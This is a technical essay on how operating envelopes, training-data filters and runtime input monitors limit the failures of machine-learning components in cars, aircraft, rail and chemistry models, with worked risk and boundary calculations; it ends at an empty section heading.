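# Operating Envelopes and Training-Data Filtering as Safety Limits on Machine-Learning Components

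## Why learned components fail outside their training data

A learned component is a part of a larger system whose behaviour engineers fit to data instead of programming by hand. Some learned components read traffic signs for cars or sort medical scans. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses a runway detector as its test case, which takes a camera image during landing and returns the position of the runway. To build such a component, developers collect labelled examples, and a training procedure adjusts a neural network's parameters until its outputs match the labels. The examples serve as the specification because nobody writes down a rule for what a runway looks like. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) calls that specification permanently incomplete, since no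 one can collect data for every possible input.

Engineers who put a learned component into an aircraft or a car limit the harm it can do at the level of the whole system. They restrict the conditions in which the system operates (its operating envelope), choose which cases go into training (a training-data filter), and check inputs during operation (a runtime monitor). If the monitor rejects an input, a fallback handles it, such as a simpler program or a human operator. All of these measures address fitted models' weakness at extrapolation, which means producing an output for an input outside the region the training data cover.

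### One small fitted curve

A neural network can fail outside its training data even when the problem has only one input and one output. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, trained a network to reproduce the curve sin x from samples with x between −π and π. Inside that range, its average error was 0.3% of the curve's average magnitude. Over the next period of the wave, from π to 3π, the error was 155.9%. A program that returned zero for every x would have had a smaller error, 100%.

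Many different curves can fit the same samples. The ninth-degree Taylor polynomial of the sine stays within about 1% of the sine on the training range, but at 3π, outside that range, the sine is zero and the polynomial is nearly 800. Aguilar and colleagues prove a limit on how reliably any test can tell two such curves apart using samples from inside the range. Let ε be the root-mean-square gap between the curves on that range, n the number of samples, σ the size of the random noise on each sample, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. Any test on those samples, including the usual check on held-back data, has at most a Φ(√n·ε/(2σ)) chance of picking the right curve in the worse of the two cases. With 100 samples and noise ten times the gap, that limit is 69%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

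The sine experiment had no noise, so its samples could in principle distinguish the sine from the polynomial. The network still went wrong because nothing in its construction favours a curve that repeats. When the researchers used their knowledge that the curve was periodic and gave the same architecture sin x and cos x instead of x, the error was 0.3% in both ranges.

A network's behavior outside the range of its training data depends on the units it is built from. The common ReLU unit outputs zero below a threshold and rises in a straight line above it, so a network of ReLU units computes a function made of straight segments. Training places the joints between segments where the data bend, but it has no data to guide it past the last data point, so the network continues there in a roughly straight line. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of x²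 on the range −3 to 3. The curve has slope 6 at the right-hand edge, so the network continues roughly along the line 6x − 9, and its error grows as (x − 3)². At x = 6 it returns about 27, where the true value is 36. A network built from sigmoid units, whose outputs level off, instead flattened near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

A ReLU network's outputs become nearly linear soon after its inputs leave the training range. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found that a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the outputs along any direction leading away from that range. It also found that the network extrapolates well if the true relation is linear and the training data cover every direction. Holding one input dimension constant during training made errors outside the range much larger. So extrapolation can succeed, but the engineer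 has to know beforehand that the true relation continues in the same form as the network's outputs.

### No dependable warning

A conventional program can stop with an error when it receives an input it has no rule for, but a network "does not fail to answer", as Rocha and colleagues put it. It applies the same arithmetic to x = 6 as to x = 2 and returns a number each time.

The confidence that a ReLU classifier attaches to its answers rises, rather than falls, on inputs far enough from the training data, as Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A classifier computes one score per class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between them. If an input is multiplied by an ever larger factor, it eventually enters a region where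 the scores change linearly with the factor, each at its own rate. The lead of the fastest-rising score then grows without limit. With two classes, a lead of 5 gives a confidence of 0.993, and a lead of 10 gives 0.99995.

The proof applies only to inputs that can grow without bound. Pixel values are bounded, so the evidence for images is experimental, and it shows a milder effect. Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as ships and dogs. Its average confidence was 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test photographs, 0.80 on pictures of house numbers and 0.83 on random noise. A confidence threshold low enough to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs would also accept 78% of the house numbers. Adding noise images to the training, with a penalty for confidence on them, lowered average confidence on noise to 0.10, the minimum possible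 with ten classes, but average confidence on photographs from a related collection, CIFAR-100, was still 0.76.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) report contrary evidence in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They tested networks on eight image and text datasets and found that, as inputs became less like the training data, outputs usually drifted towards a constant, the one that would minimise training error if the network gave the same answer for every input. For a classifier, that constant is the mix of class frequencies, which means low confidence. They trace the drift to the later layers, where unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals, so the network's fixed terms dominate the output. Rocha and colleagues accept both findings but assign them to different settings. They associate runaway outputs with networks that have few inputs and no bound on the output, and constant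 outputs with large networks that normalise their internal signals.

The drift is of limited help to an engineer. Kang and colleagues found exceptions, including adversarial inputs (inputs deliberately altered to mislead the network), and they do not claim to know when engineers can rely on the effect. When the output is a quantity such as a distance, a drift to the average also produces an ordinary-looking number. Rocha and colleagues think this may be more dangerous than an extreme value, because people are less likely to suspect a mid-range one.

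Methods designed to estimate uncertainty can also fail outside the training data. A popular method trains several networks on the same data and treats disagreement between them as a warning. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (2025) reports that, for networks predicting the energy of arrangements of atoms, this disagreement sometimes levelled off or shrank as the arrangements became less like the training data. One suspected cause is that the units in all the networks had saturated, so the outputs stopped changing. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) compares four uncertainty methods on a toy curve and reports error bands that were similar inside the training interval but visibly different outside it. Validating such a method only on familiar data therefore does not show what its error bands will look like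 elsewhere.

### What counts as inside the data

So far "inside" has meant within a range on a line. With more inputs, it usually means within the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the training points. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) describes the hull as a line segment in one dimension, a polygon in two and a polyhedron in three. Prediction is called interpolation for new points inside the hull and extrapolation for those outside it.

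A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in 3,072 dimensions. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that above about 100 dimensions practically every new point lies outside the convex hull of the training data. They start from a theorem of Bárány and Füredi on points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, a new point almost surely falls inside the hull only if the training set holds more than 2^(d/2)/d points, which is about 11 trillion at d = 100. This happens because the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies mostly near its surface. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives the same reason. The outermost 1% of the radius holds 3% of the volume in a three-dimensional ball and 63% in a 100-dimensional one. Nearly every sample is therefore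 close to the surface, and a new one is likely to fall outside the hull of the others.

Balestriero and colleagues also measured real photographs, which do not fill a ball evenly. They passed CIFAR images through a pretrained network and kept a random subset of the 512 numbers in its internal representation. With 10 numbers, 92% of the test images lay inside the hull of the training images. The share fell to 21% with 20 numbers and to zero with 30. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that, in raw pixels, every CIFAR-10 test image lies outside the hull. Networks still classify most of those images correctly, and Balestriero and colleagues conclude that hull membership is a poor guide to accuracy. The strict definition counts both a routine test photograph and the value 3π in the sine example as extrapolation.

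Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objects that hull membership should be tested in a network's internal representation rather than in pixel space. If two training points sit at the ends of an arc, a new point halfway along the arc is between them on the curve but outside their convex hull, which is the straight segment joining them. Image data may curve through pixel space in a similar way. Bonnasse-Gahot compressed the 128 numbers in the last hidden layer of several small networks to eight or fewer with almost no loss of accuracy, and most test images lay inside the hull in the compressed space. Even there, distance to the nearest training examples tracked accuracy better than hull membership did.

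This restores support for the everyday idea that networks work near their data, but a safety engineer should be wary of drawing the boundary in a compressed space. That space is specific to one trained network, and training discards whatever the task did not require. According to the National Academies, a classifier learns only the features that separate its known classes, so it may represent a new kind of object that differs in other ways as if it were familiar. The hull of the raw training data is not a usable boundary either, and *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022) does not treat every point outside it as out-of-distribution (OOD), the general term for inputs unlike the training data. Drawing a boundary requires choosing a representation and a measure of distance, and the choice can be wrong.

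It also matters how new cases differ from the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while the relation between an input and its correct label, p(y|x), stays the same. Its example is a vision model that learned from daytime images and then works at night, when signs still have the same meanings. Semantic shift changes the content of the scene, for instance by adding a class of object that the training data never contained. A classifier can still be right under covariate shift, but it usually has no correct label for an object of a new class, so any label it gives is wrong.

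Some shifts change only how often familiar kinds of input appear. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system trained on a university hospital's patients and then used at a hospital with many military veterans or rural patients. Statistical training allows more errors on rare cases to reduce errors on common ones, so the error rate rises when the rare cases become common.

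### Three places to set a limit

Hodge and colleagues distinguish three reasons a traffic-sign detector for European cars may fail on a sign. The sign may fall outside the conditions the makers built the car for, as a Chinese sign does. It may fall within those conditions but appear in too few training images, as a rare European sign might. Or the network may not have learned the sign because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score, at the expense of that sign.

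Engineers can intervene at three points: the conditions in which the car drives, the images used for training, and the inputs accepted on the road. The first is the operating envelope, which road, aviation and rail standards call an operational design domain (ODD) once someone has formally declared it. Limiting the car to Europe keeps it from encountering Chinese signs, if something enforces the limit. The National Academies give the example of a car that may drive itself only on freeways, by day and in good weather. That car needs a detector for daylight and fog, and if the detector is a learned component, it will make mistakes too.

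A training-data filter acts earlier and changes only what the network learns. Suppose the developers delete every Chinese sign from the training images. The network then learns only European signs and may classify them more accurately. But if the car encounters a Chinese sign, the network will still give it a European label. The filter doesn't remove Chinese signs from the road, so it contains errors only when the envelope or a monitor keeps such signs away from the component.

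A runtime monitor evaluates each input while the system runs. Most monitors look for unfamiliar inputs. Dario and colleagues, following earlier work by Guerin and others, call unfamiliarity at best a rough proxy for error, since a network can produce a correct output for an unfamiliar image and an incorrect one for a familiar image. They use the term out-of-model-scope (OMS) only for inputs on which the particular model fails, whether or not those inputs resemble the training data.

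### The remaining risk

A short equation shows how these limits combine. Let p_in and p_out be the shares of cases inside and outside the envelope. The monitor has a false-alarm rate a, the share of inside cases that it wrongly refuses, and a missed-detection rate m, the share of outside cases that it wrongly accepts. The component fails at rate e_in inside the envelope and e_out outside it, and the fallback fails at rate e_fb. The overall failure rate is then

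R = p_in[(1 − a)e_in + a e_fb] + p_out[m e_out + (1 − m)e_fb]

Take some invented numbers. One case in a hundred falls outside the envelope (p_out = 0.01). The component fails once in 10,000 cases inside (e_in = 0.0001) and once in five outside (e_out = 0.2), and the fallback fails once in 1,000 (e_fb = 0.001). Without a monitor every input reaches the component, and R = 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.2, or about 0.0021. The rare outside cases account for 95% of it. Now add a monitor with a = 0.05 and m = 0.1:

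| Case | What the system uses | Term | Failures per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside, accepted | Component | p_in(1 − a)e_in | 0.000094 |
| Inside, refused (false alarm) | Fallback | p_in a e_fb | 0.000050 |
| Outside, accepted (missed detection) | Component | p_out m e_out | 0.000200 |
| Outside, refused | Fallback | p_out(1 − m)e_fb | 0.000009 |
| Total | | R | 0.000353 |

The monitor cuts risk about sixfold, to 0.00035, and missed detections account for 57% of the remaining risk. Inside the envelope, however, it raises the failure rate from 0.000099 to 0.000144, because the fallback is worse than the component on ordinary cases. It also rejects nearly 6% of all inputs, and about 85% of those rejections are false alarms.

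With the same numbers and no monitor, a training-data filter that halves e_in reduces R by only 2%. If the filter also raises e_out from 0.2 to 0.3, because the network has now seen even less data from outside the envelope, R rises to about 0.0030, nearly 50% higher than without filtering.

The equation multiplies m by e_out, which is correct only if the monitor's mistakes are independent of the component's. If the inputs the monitor misses are also the ones the component gets wrong, the missed-detection term could be as large as 0.001, five times the figure in the table.

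## How an operating envelope is specified

The risk equation assumes that cases have already been divided into those inside the envelope and those outside it. Engineers have to write that division down precisely enough for testers to choose cases on both sides and for a monitor to check it during operation. The written form is called the operational design domain (ODD), a term that aviation and rail borrowed from the car industry.

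### From cars to aircraft and trains

SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines the ODD in J3016, its vocabulary for driving automation. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up*, quote the definition as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". The definition's examples are limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. An ODD therefore states what the makers intended, and a car may still drive badly within its ODD or drive well in conditions they never considered.

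Later documents gave manufacturers a common way to write such statements. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2020), an industry group, published a shared vocabulary for describing an ODD. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) then set requirements for a hierarchical taxonomy of operating conditions and for the format of an ODD definition. The standard applies mainly to automation levels 3 and 4, at which a car drives itself only in some conditions. A level 5 car could drive itself anywhere, so its ODD has no limits.

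An operational design domain (ODD) written in general terms has to match a real place. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance Framework* (2023) therefore asks developers to name a target operational domain, the actual location where the vehicle will run. A generic ODD may fit several such locations or none, and a vehicle built for an ODD that fits none has no practical use.

Aircraft makers already wrote down the conditions in which an aircraft must work. According to Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, a learned component changes the next step, which is getting from that written description to a set of training data. They also argue that aviation cannot simply adopt the car standards, because its regulators work differently and demand stricter assurance, and because any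 new method has to fit existing aerospace practice.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adapted the definition to apply to a particular "AI/ML constituent". In the version that Dario and colleagues quote, an ODD is the set of conditions in which engineers designed the constituent to work, again with limits on environment, geography and time of day as examples. A constituent is one or more learned models together with the hardware and software that prepare their inputs and process their outputs. Unlike J3016, which attaches the ODD to a driving system or feature, EASA attaches it to a part inside a larger system. An aircraft can therefore contain several ODDs, one for each layer of the design, and their limits can differ.

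The newest definition of an operational design domain (ODD) is in DIN DKE SPEC 99004, a rail specification that DIN, the German standards institute, published in May 2025. It defines the ODD as the operational domain for which engineers designed a given AI system or feature. One of the ten purposes it gives for an ODD is to help developers work out which sensors or data the system needs to detect that it has left its limits. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), who work at the train maker Alstom, report in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that railways so far use AI only in functions that are not critical to safety.

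### Ranges and relations

A specification consists of a list of parameters, each with a permitted range, and a set of relations that rule out some combinations of values.

For aircraft, Kaakai and colleagues sort the parameters into three groups. Environmental parameters describe conditions outside the aircraft, such as air temperature, wind, ice and dust, or the brightness and blur that affect a camera. Operational parameters describe the aircraft's own state, including altitude, speed and roll angle. System health parameters cover whether the component must keep working after a failure elsewhere, such as a failed sensor or a damaged control surface. Where it matters, the specification also includes how often each value occurs, because training data should match these frequencies as well as the limits.

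Road specifications divide operating conditions in different ways. Fraunhofer's *Operational Design Domain* divides them into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as other traffic. *ESPLANADE* (Warg, 2020), the final report of a Swedish project on the safety of automated vehicles, separates external conditions from internal ones, which include the person in the car. If the system may hand control back to a driver, the time that driver needs to take over belongs in the operational design domain, and engineers can estimate that time from usage statistics.

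Lefebvre Renard and colleagues illustrate the rail definition with a much smaller example, which does not come from a railway. Confiance.ai, a French research programme, had a model that looks for defects in photographs of welds. Experts on the process set limits on three things:

- the brightness of the image
- its rotation, between −30° and +30°
- the displacement of the welded piece within the image, up to 5 millimetres

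In a factory, a fixed lamp, camera and clamp can keep the lighting, camera position and part position constant. An aircraft maker cannot control temperature or wind, so most aviation parameters must be measured or forecast.

Three separate ranges define a box in which every combination of values is permitted. Kaakai and colleagues point out that the true operational design domain (ODD) is often only part of that box. Fraunhofer's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs* gives snow as a reason, because it reduces the available braking force, so a following distance that is safe on a dry road is too short on a snowy one.

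The relation is easy to write down for a car that has to stop within the distance its sensors cover. Braking from speed v takes about v²/(2μg), where μ is the friction between tyre and road and g is 9.8 m/s². If s is the sensors' range, the ODD needs the condition

v² ≤ 2μg·s

Suppose s is 50 metres. With μ = 0.7, a plausible value for dry asphalt, the car can stop in time from about 94 km/h. With μ = 0.2, for packed snow, the limit is about 50 km/h, and any delay before braking lowers both figures. An ODD that listed "up to 90 km/h" and "snow permitted" as separate conditions would allow 90 km/h in snow, where the stopping distance is about 160 metres.

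A single well-chosen parameter can limit how two quantities vary together. The ODD of Dario and colleagues' runway detector limits the distance to the runway to between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles, and the angle of the descent path to between 2.2° and 3.8°. Because the angle relates height to distance, the ODD allows heights of roughly 700 to 1,210 feet at 3 nautical miles, but only 19 to 32 feet at 0.08 nautical miles. Separate limits on distance and height, with heights from 19 to 1,210 feet, would have admitted an aircraft 1,200 feet up and less than 500 feet from the runway.

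### A flight envelope, worked through

Kaakai and colleagues' main example starts from the flight envelope of a whole aircraft, which is the set of combinations of altitude and Mach number (speed divided by the local speed of sound) at which it may fly. One learned model is meant to work only during take-off, so the constituent that contains it receives the take-off part of the envelope, from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The developers have too little take-off data from below sea level, so they give the model itself a smaller operational design domain (ODD) that starts at 0 feet.

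The paper then sorts data points by their position. Nominal points lie in the interior of an ODD, and outliers lie outside it. At an edge case, exactly one parameter is at its minimum or maximum. At a corner case, two or more are. (The paper's formal definition asks for only one, which would make every edge case a corner case too, but all its examples have two.) The same point can belong to different categories for the model and for the constituent around it:

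| Mach number and altitude | For the model | For the constituent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 at 0 ft | Edge case | Nominal |
| 0.4 at 0 ft | Corner case | Edge case |
| 0.4 at −1,300 ft | Outlier | Corner case |
| 0 at 15,000 ft | Infeasible corner | Infeasible corner |

The last row describes an aircraft standing still on a runway at an altitude of 15,000 feet. The two ranges allow this combination, but no airport has a runway that high, so both ODDs are five-sided figures rather than rectangles.

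The third row matters most for safety. A take-off from below sea level is a legitimate input for the constituent but not for the model. Kaakai and colleagues require the constituent to accept this input and separately require that the model never receive it. Something between them, such as a filter in the input-processing software or a switch to a different function, must divert it. They also require developers to keep outliers out of the training data, but they do not treat that exclusion as protection in operation.

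Two further categories cover points that look nominal but are not. One is the inlier, a point that enters the ODD through a processing error. In the paper's example, software scales a reading of 20,000 feet down to 2,000 feet, which puts the point in the middle of the take-off range. An independent altitude source would expose the error.

A novelty point lies inside every listed range but would lie outside the ODD if one more parameter were listed. The example ODD omits air temperature. The speed of sound rises with temperature, so an aircraft at the same true airspeed has a lower Mach number on a warm day. The model then receives a Mach number that is within range but corresponded to a different airspeed in the training data. Kaakai and colleagues illustrate this with a shift from Mach 0.3 to 0.225, which is larger than weather could produce. Warming from 0°C to 30°C lowers the Mach number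 by about 5%, to 0.285, which is still easily enough to mislead a component that has learned a precise relation.

### Keeping a vehicle inside its ODD

A specification limits risk only if the system stays within it. *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* (2020), a paper from the ESPLANADE project, proposes four generic strategies for this, which differ in when they take effect. Warg's report describes them.

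Engineers can build a limit into the driving feature. If the software never drives faster than 60 km/h, the vehicle does not need to check a 60 km/h limit on the road. The system can also check a condition before it accepts a trip and refuse control if the condition does not hold. Engineers can define other conditions statically, before any trip starts, with a stored map of permitted roads, for example. The vehicle has to measure all remaining conditions with its sensors while it drives.

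The built-in limits, advance checks and static definitions lower p_out in the risk equation, the share of cases that arrive from outside the envelope. Measurement on the road is a form of runtime monitoring and produces false alarms and missed detections, which is a reason to settle as many conditions as possible before the vehicle moves. However, advance checks can become outdated, since weather that was acceptable at departure may not be an hour later.

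The system also has to detect conditions ahead of the vehicle. If the ODD excludes fog, a truck that detects fog only on entering it has already left the ODD. In one of ESPLANADE's use cases, a truck drives itself on a motorway and continuously checks that it is within its ODD and will remain there. When it detects that the ODD is about to end, it starts to hand control to the driver, and if the driver does not respond, it brakes to a standstill in its lane. CEDR, the association of European road authorities, says that earlier information usually gives an automated vehicle more ways to respond.

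Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren (2025) build on the four strategies in *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems*, but concede that the strategies will sometimes fail. In their argument, the models the car uses to judge risk are valid only within the ODD, so staying inside it is one of the goals that the whole safety case depends on. However, the conditions that trigger an exit may not predict it in time, and the car may end up outside the ODD. They call this a residual risk that will always be present, and expect it to shrink as evidence accumulates.

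### How a specification fails

The strategies enforce the specification even where it is wrong. The hardest mistake to catch is a missing parameter, like temperature in the take-off example. A monitor checks only the listed parameters, so it always accepts a novelty point. Kaakai and colleagues observe that if engineers could detect such points during operation, they would already have added the relevant feature to the list. A check on outputs can catch the problem if the component's answer falls outside a plausible range. Otherwise, engineers have to prevent it by searching thoroughly for parameters during development.

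Published taxonomies help with that search because they list issues other engineers have already met, but none guarantees completeness, according to the University of York's *Defining the operating environment*. A very detailed description can also become too large to work with. York's guidance suggests starting with a coarse description that covers the whole environment, then refining each element in turn.

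A range can also be wrong. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so if the range stops there, either the designers meant to exclude these aircraft or someone missed a requirement. If someone missed a requirement, aircraft in service will reach Mach 0.5 and the component will receive inputs that nobody trained or tested it for. Kaakai and colleagues want engineers to analyse outliers from service and revise the ODD when they find such a gap. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues warn that when a shift in the data forces developers to retrain a model, the ODD also has to go through change management, which is slow and expensive.

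Some operating conditions are easy to state but hard to measure. Dario and colleagues' operational design domain (ODD) for runway images requires clear daylight, no fog or rain, and a fully visible runway. Their images came with records of the aircraft's position and attitude but not the weather, so their ODD monitor checked only the geometry. They later added fog, blur and noise to 2,212 test images but left the position records unchanged, so the monitor could not detect the alterations. A real aircraft could obtain weather reports, but visibility would still be hard to check, because a system must find the runway in an image before it can confirm that the whole runway is visible, and finding the runway is the learned component's own task.

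Ranges that are each right on their own can be wrong in combination, as with speed and snow. Testing can miss this if engineers vary one parameter at a time. The runway ODD has six geometric parameters. Pushing each to its two limits while holding the others in mid-range tests 12 edge cases, but none of the 64 combinations in which all six are at a limit. Separate ranges also cannot set a tighter roll limit near the ground. The ODD permits 10° of roll throughout the approach, which may be reasonable 3 nautical miles out, but the same range applies at 0.08 nautical miles, when the aircraft is about 19 to 32 feet up.

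### When people and models find different conditions hard

Ryan and McDermid, safety researchers at the University of York, raise the more basic objection that people write an ODD in terms that matter to people, such as rain, fog, road layout and lane markings. A neural network receives arrays of numbers, and its performance may vary with factors that no such description includes.

Ryan and McDermid start from how ODDs work for ordinary machinery. Engineers design a pump to work within a temperature range, and a simple sensor can detect when the temperature leaves it. A human operator, who understands the environment much as the designers did, can also step in. Neither safeguard carries over to a learned component in an autonomous system. The network does not understand context, and its performance is uncertain even in the conditions its developers chose. They therefore think that writing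 the ODD more tightly, testing more edge cases and adding training data will at best close a few more gaps and at worst give engineers false confidence.

In their first example, an object detector labels street art on a building as a bus, although a person would find nothing difficult about the scene. Their second is the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an automated test car struck a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The system kept reclassifying her and lost track of her path as it did so. The crash is weaker evidence for their thesis than the street art. It shows a component failing on an ordinary road, but the system also failed to warn a distracted safety driver, and better engineering around the component might have saved the pedestrian despite the same misclassifications.

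Ryan and McDermid propose starting with the human description, training the model, and then probing it to find the conditions in which it works. Engineers would use the findings to design monitors and other safeguards, and would retrain only where a gap was dangerous and nothing else could cover it. The monitors would watch for conditions in which this particular model fails, without assuming that these are fog and rain. Retraining could change the conditions in which the model works, so engineers would have to repeat some of the work after each update.

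The proposal is a short position paper that reports no experiment and describes its own feasibility as uncertain. Dario and colleagues' analysis suggests one obstacle. They call the set of inputs on which a model is correct purely theoretical, because defining it exactly would require the right answer for every possible input. Probing can only sample that set. Someone would also have to translate the findings from the model's internal numbers into conditions that a safety engineer can use.

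Engineers can instead translate the human description into properties of the model's input. Cappi and colleagues did this for vision-based landing, in work that Dario and colleagues describe and build on. They used the camera's geometry to project the limits on the aircraft's position and attitude into the image. For example, if a runway is 45 metres wide and the camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels, the runway's width in the image is 2,000 × 45 divided by the distance in metres, or about 16 pixels at 3 nautical miles and about 610 pixels at 0.08 nautical miles. The limit on distance then becomes a requirement to detect runways between about 16 and 610 pixels wide, and engineers can check both the training images and the model against it. Cappi and colleagues also defined the visual elements that people use to find a runway.

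The translation is useful because it exposes mismatches between a specification and a dataset. Dario and colleagues compared the geometric limits with the 12,212 synthetic training images in LARD, a public collection of landing scenes that Cappi and colleagues had assessed against their ODD. Only 7,868 images (64%) fell within the limits.

It answers only part of the objection. Projecting a distance limit into pixels converts a condition chosen by people into the model's units, and the visual elements are again those that people rely on. Neither step would reveal that a network fails on, for example, a certain texture beside the runway if nobody had listed texture. Dario and colleagues note that system-level boundaries do not always match the boundaries that matter in the data. Engineers have to compute a boundary around the training data to find limits that nobody listed.

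## How a boundary is drawn from training data

Once engineers have listed the parameters of an operational design domain (ODD), software can compute a boundary from recorded cases. Engineers can use that boundary to propose an ODD, to check one that experts wrote, or to reject inputs during operation. Because the recorded cases are a finite set of points, every method needs a rule for which of the space between and around them to include. The simplest methods store only two numbers per parameter, while the most refined can store every recorded case.

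### Ranges and hulls

The simplest boundary consists of the lowest and highest training values of each parameter, and it accepts an input if every value lies within its range. These ranges are quick to compute and easy to review. However, because the boundary checks each parameter separately, it can accept combinations that never appeared in the data. For example, a road operational design domain (ODD) with separate limits on speed and snow can accept high speed in heavy snow, even if the two never occurred together in training.

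The problem grows quickly with the number of parameters. Suppose the valid conditions form a ball that just touches every side of the box. In two dimensions the ball is a disc, which fills 79% of the square. In three dimensions it fills 52% of the cube, and in ten dimensions it fills only 0.25%, so almost all of the box contains no valid conditions. This empty space is in the corners. A ten-dimensional cube has 1,024 corners, each more than three times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball.

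A box also rejects some valid inputs, because a new value can be higher or lower than all the earlier ones. If n training values and one new value come independently from the same distribution, the chance that the new value falls outside the training range is 2/(n + 1). With ten independent parameters, the box rejects about 18% of valid inputs after 100 training cases and about 2% after 1,000. A faulty extreme reading in the training data stretches the range, so the box can accept invalid inputs.

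The convex hull of the training points excludes the empty corners of a bounding box but includes any dent or hole in the data. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) computed the hull of 1,000 points drawn from two separate discs. The hull's overlap with the discs, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover, was 0.49, where 1 is a perfect match. The overlap was this low because the hull included the empty strip between the discs.

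In many dimensions the hull errs in the other direction and leaves out valid inputs, as it did with Balestriero and colleagues' photographs.

### Leverage and the applicability domain

Chemists call the boundary around a model's training data its applicability domain. They use it with structure-activity models, known as QSARs, which predict a property of a chemical, such as its toxicity, from its structure or from numbers such as its molecular weight, called descriptors. In 2004 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, agreed five principles for validating these models for regulatory use. A model should have:

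- a defined endpoint, meaning the property it predicts
- an unambiguous algorithm
- a defined domain of applicability
- measures of how well it fits its data and predicts new cases
- an explanation in terms of chemical mechanism, if possible

The OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2007) illustrates the domain with a model of the narcotic effect of alcohols. The training set contains ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol. Pentanol is inside the domain because its molecular weight lies between those of two training alcohols. Methanol is lighter than all of them and octanol is heavier, so both are outside.

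For models with several descriptors, the guidance warns that ranges and hulls can both enclose empty space, and that hulls take long to compute when there are many descriptors. It describes leverage as a common alternative. Leverage measures how far a chemical lies from the centre of the training set, relative to the spread of the data. For a straight-line model with one descriptor x, n training chemicals and a mean training value x̄, it is

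h(x) = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

The usual warning threshold for leverage is 3p/n, where p is the number of descriptors plus one and n is the number of training chemicals. The leverages of the training chemicals always add up to p, so the threshold is three times their average.

In one example from the OECD guidance, a model trained on 86 chemicals predicts toxicity to the fathead minnow, a small fish. Its only descriptor is the logarithm of the ratio of a chemical's concentration in octanol to its concentration in water, so p is 2 and the leverage threshold is 6/86, or about 0.07. Six of the training chemicals and two of the eight test chemicals exceed it. A training chemical with high leverage pulls the fitted line towards itself, so it doesn't look like an outlier. The guidance says that it may be appropriate to exclude such chemicals from the training set.

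A leverage check can accept a query that falls in a gap in the training data. Suppose a straight-line model has eight training values, 1 to 4 and 12 to 15, and receives the query 8. The mean of the training values is 8, so the query's leverage is 1/8, or 0.125, the lowest possible value. The threshold is 6/8, or 0.75, so the check accepts the query even though the nearest training values are 4 and 12. The check would accept any query from about −4.5 to 20.5, a wider range than the 1 to 15 that the training values span.

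Accepting 8 makes sense if the true relation is a straight line. Leverage is proportional to the uncertainty that noise in the training data causes in the fitted line, and with data on both sides of the gap, that uncertainty is lowest in the middle. But the gap contains no data to show whether the relation bends there. A neural network's fit can bend anywhere, so low leverage does not show that its predictions in the gap are reliable.

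The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023), which guides regulators in assessing these models, does not require leverage or any other particular method for drawing the domain. Assessors should normally disregard a prediction for a substance that is clearly outside the domain, but they can accept a justification for using it, such as that an experimental test is technically impossible. COM, a committee that advises the UK government on chemicals that cause mutations, also makes falling within the domain a condition for using a prediction when no test data exist.

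### One-class support vector machines

A one-class support vector machine can leave a gap in the data outside its boundary. It needs only examples of valid cases. With the common Gaussian version, it places a bell-shaped bump, called a kernel, on training points and accepts an input x where the weighted sum of the bumps is high enough:

Σ aᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / (2w²)) ≥ ρ

Here w is the width of each bump, and training sets the weights aᵢ and the cut-off ρ. Many of the weights are usually zero, so the boundary depends only on the remaining points, called support vectors. With the eight training values in the example and a width of 1, the sum at 8 is tiny, so the machine rejects the query.

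The developer also chooses a number ν, which limits the share of training points that can fall outside the boundary (up to 5% when ν = 0.05). Leaving some points out keeps a few faulty records from stretching the boundary, but it can also exclude rare valid conditions. If w is too large, the bumps merge and the boundary fills in dents and gaps, much as a hull does.

### The kernel-based ODD

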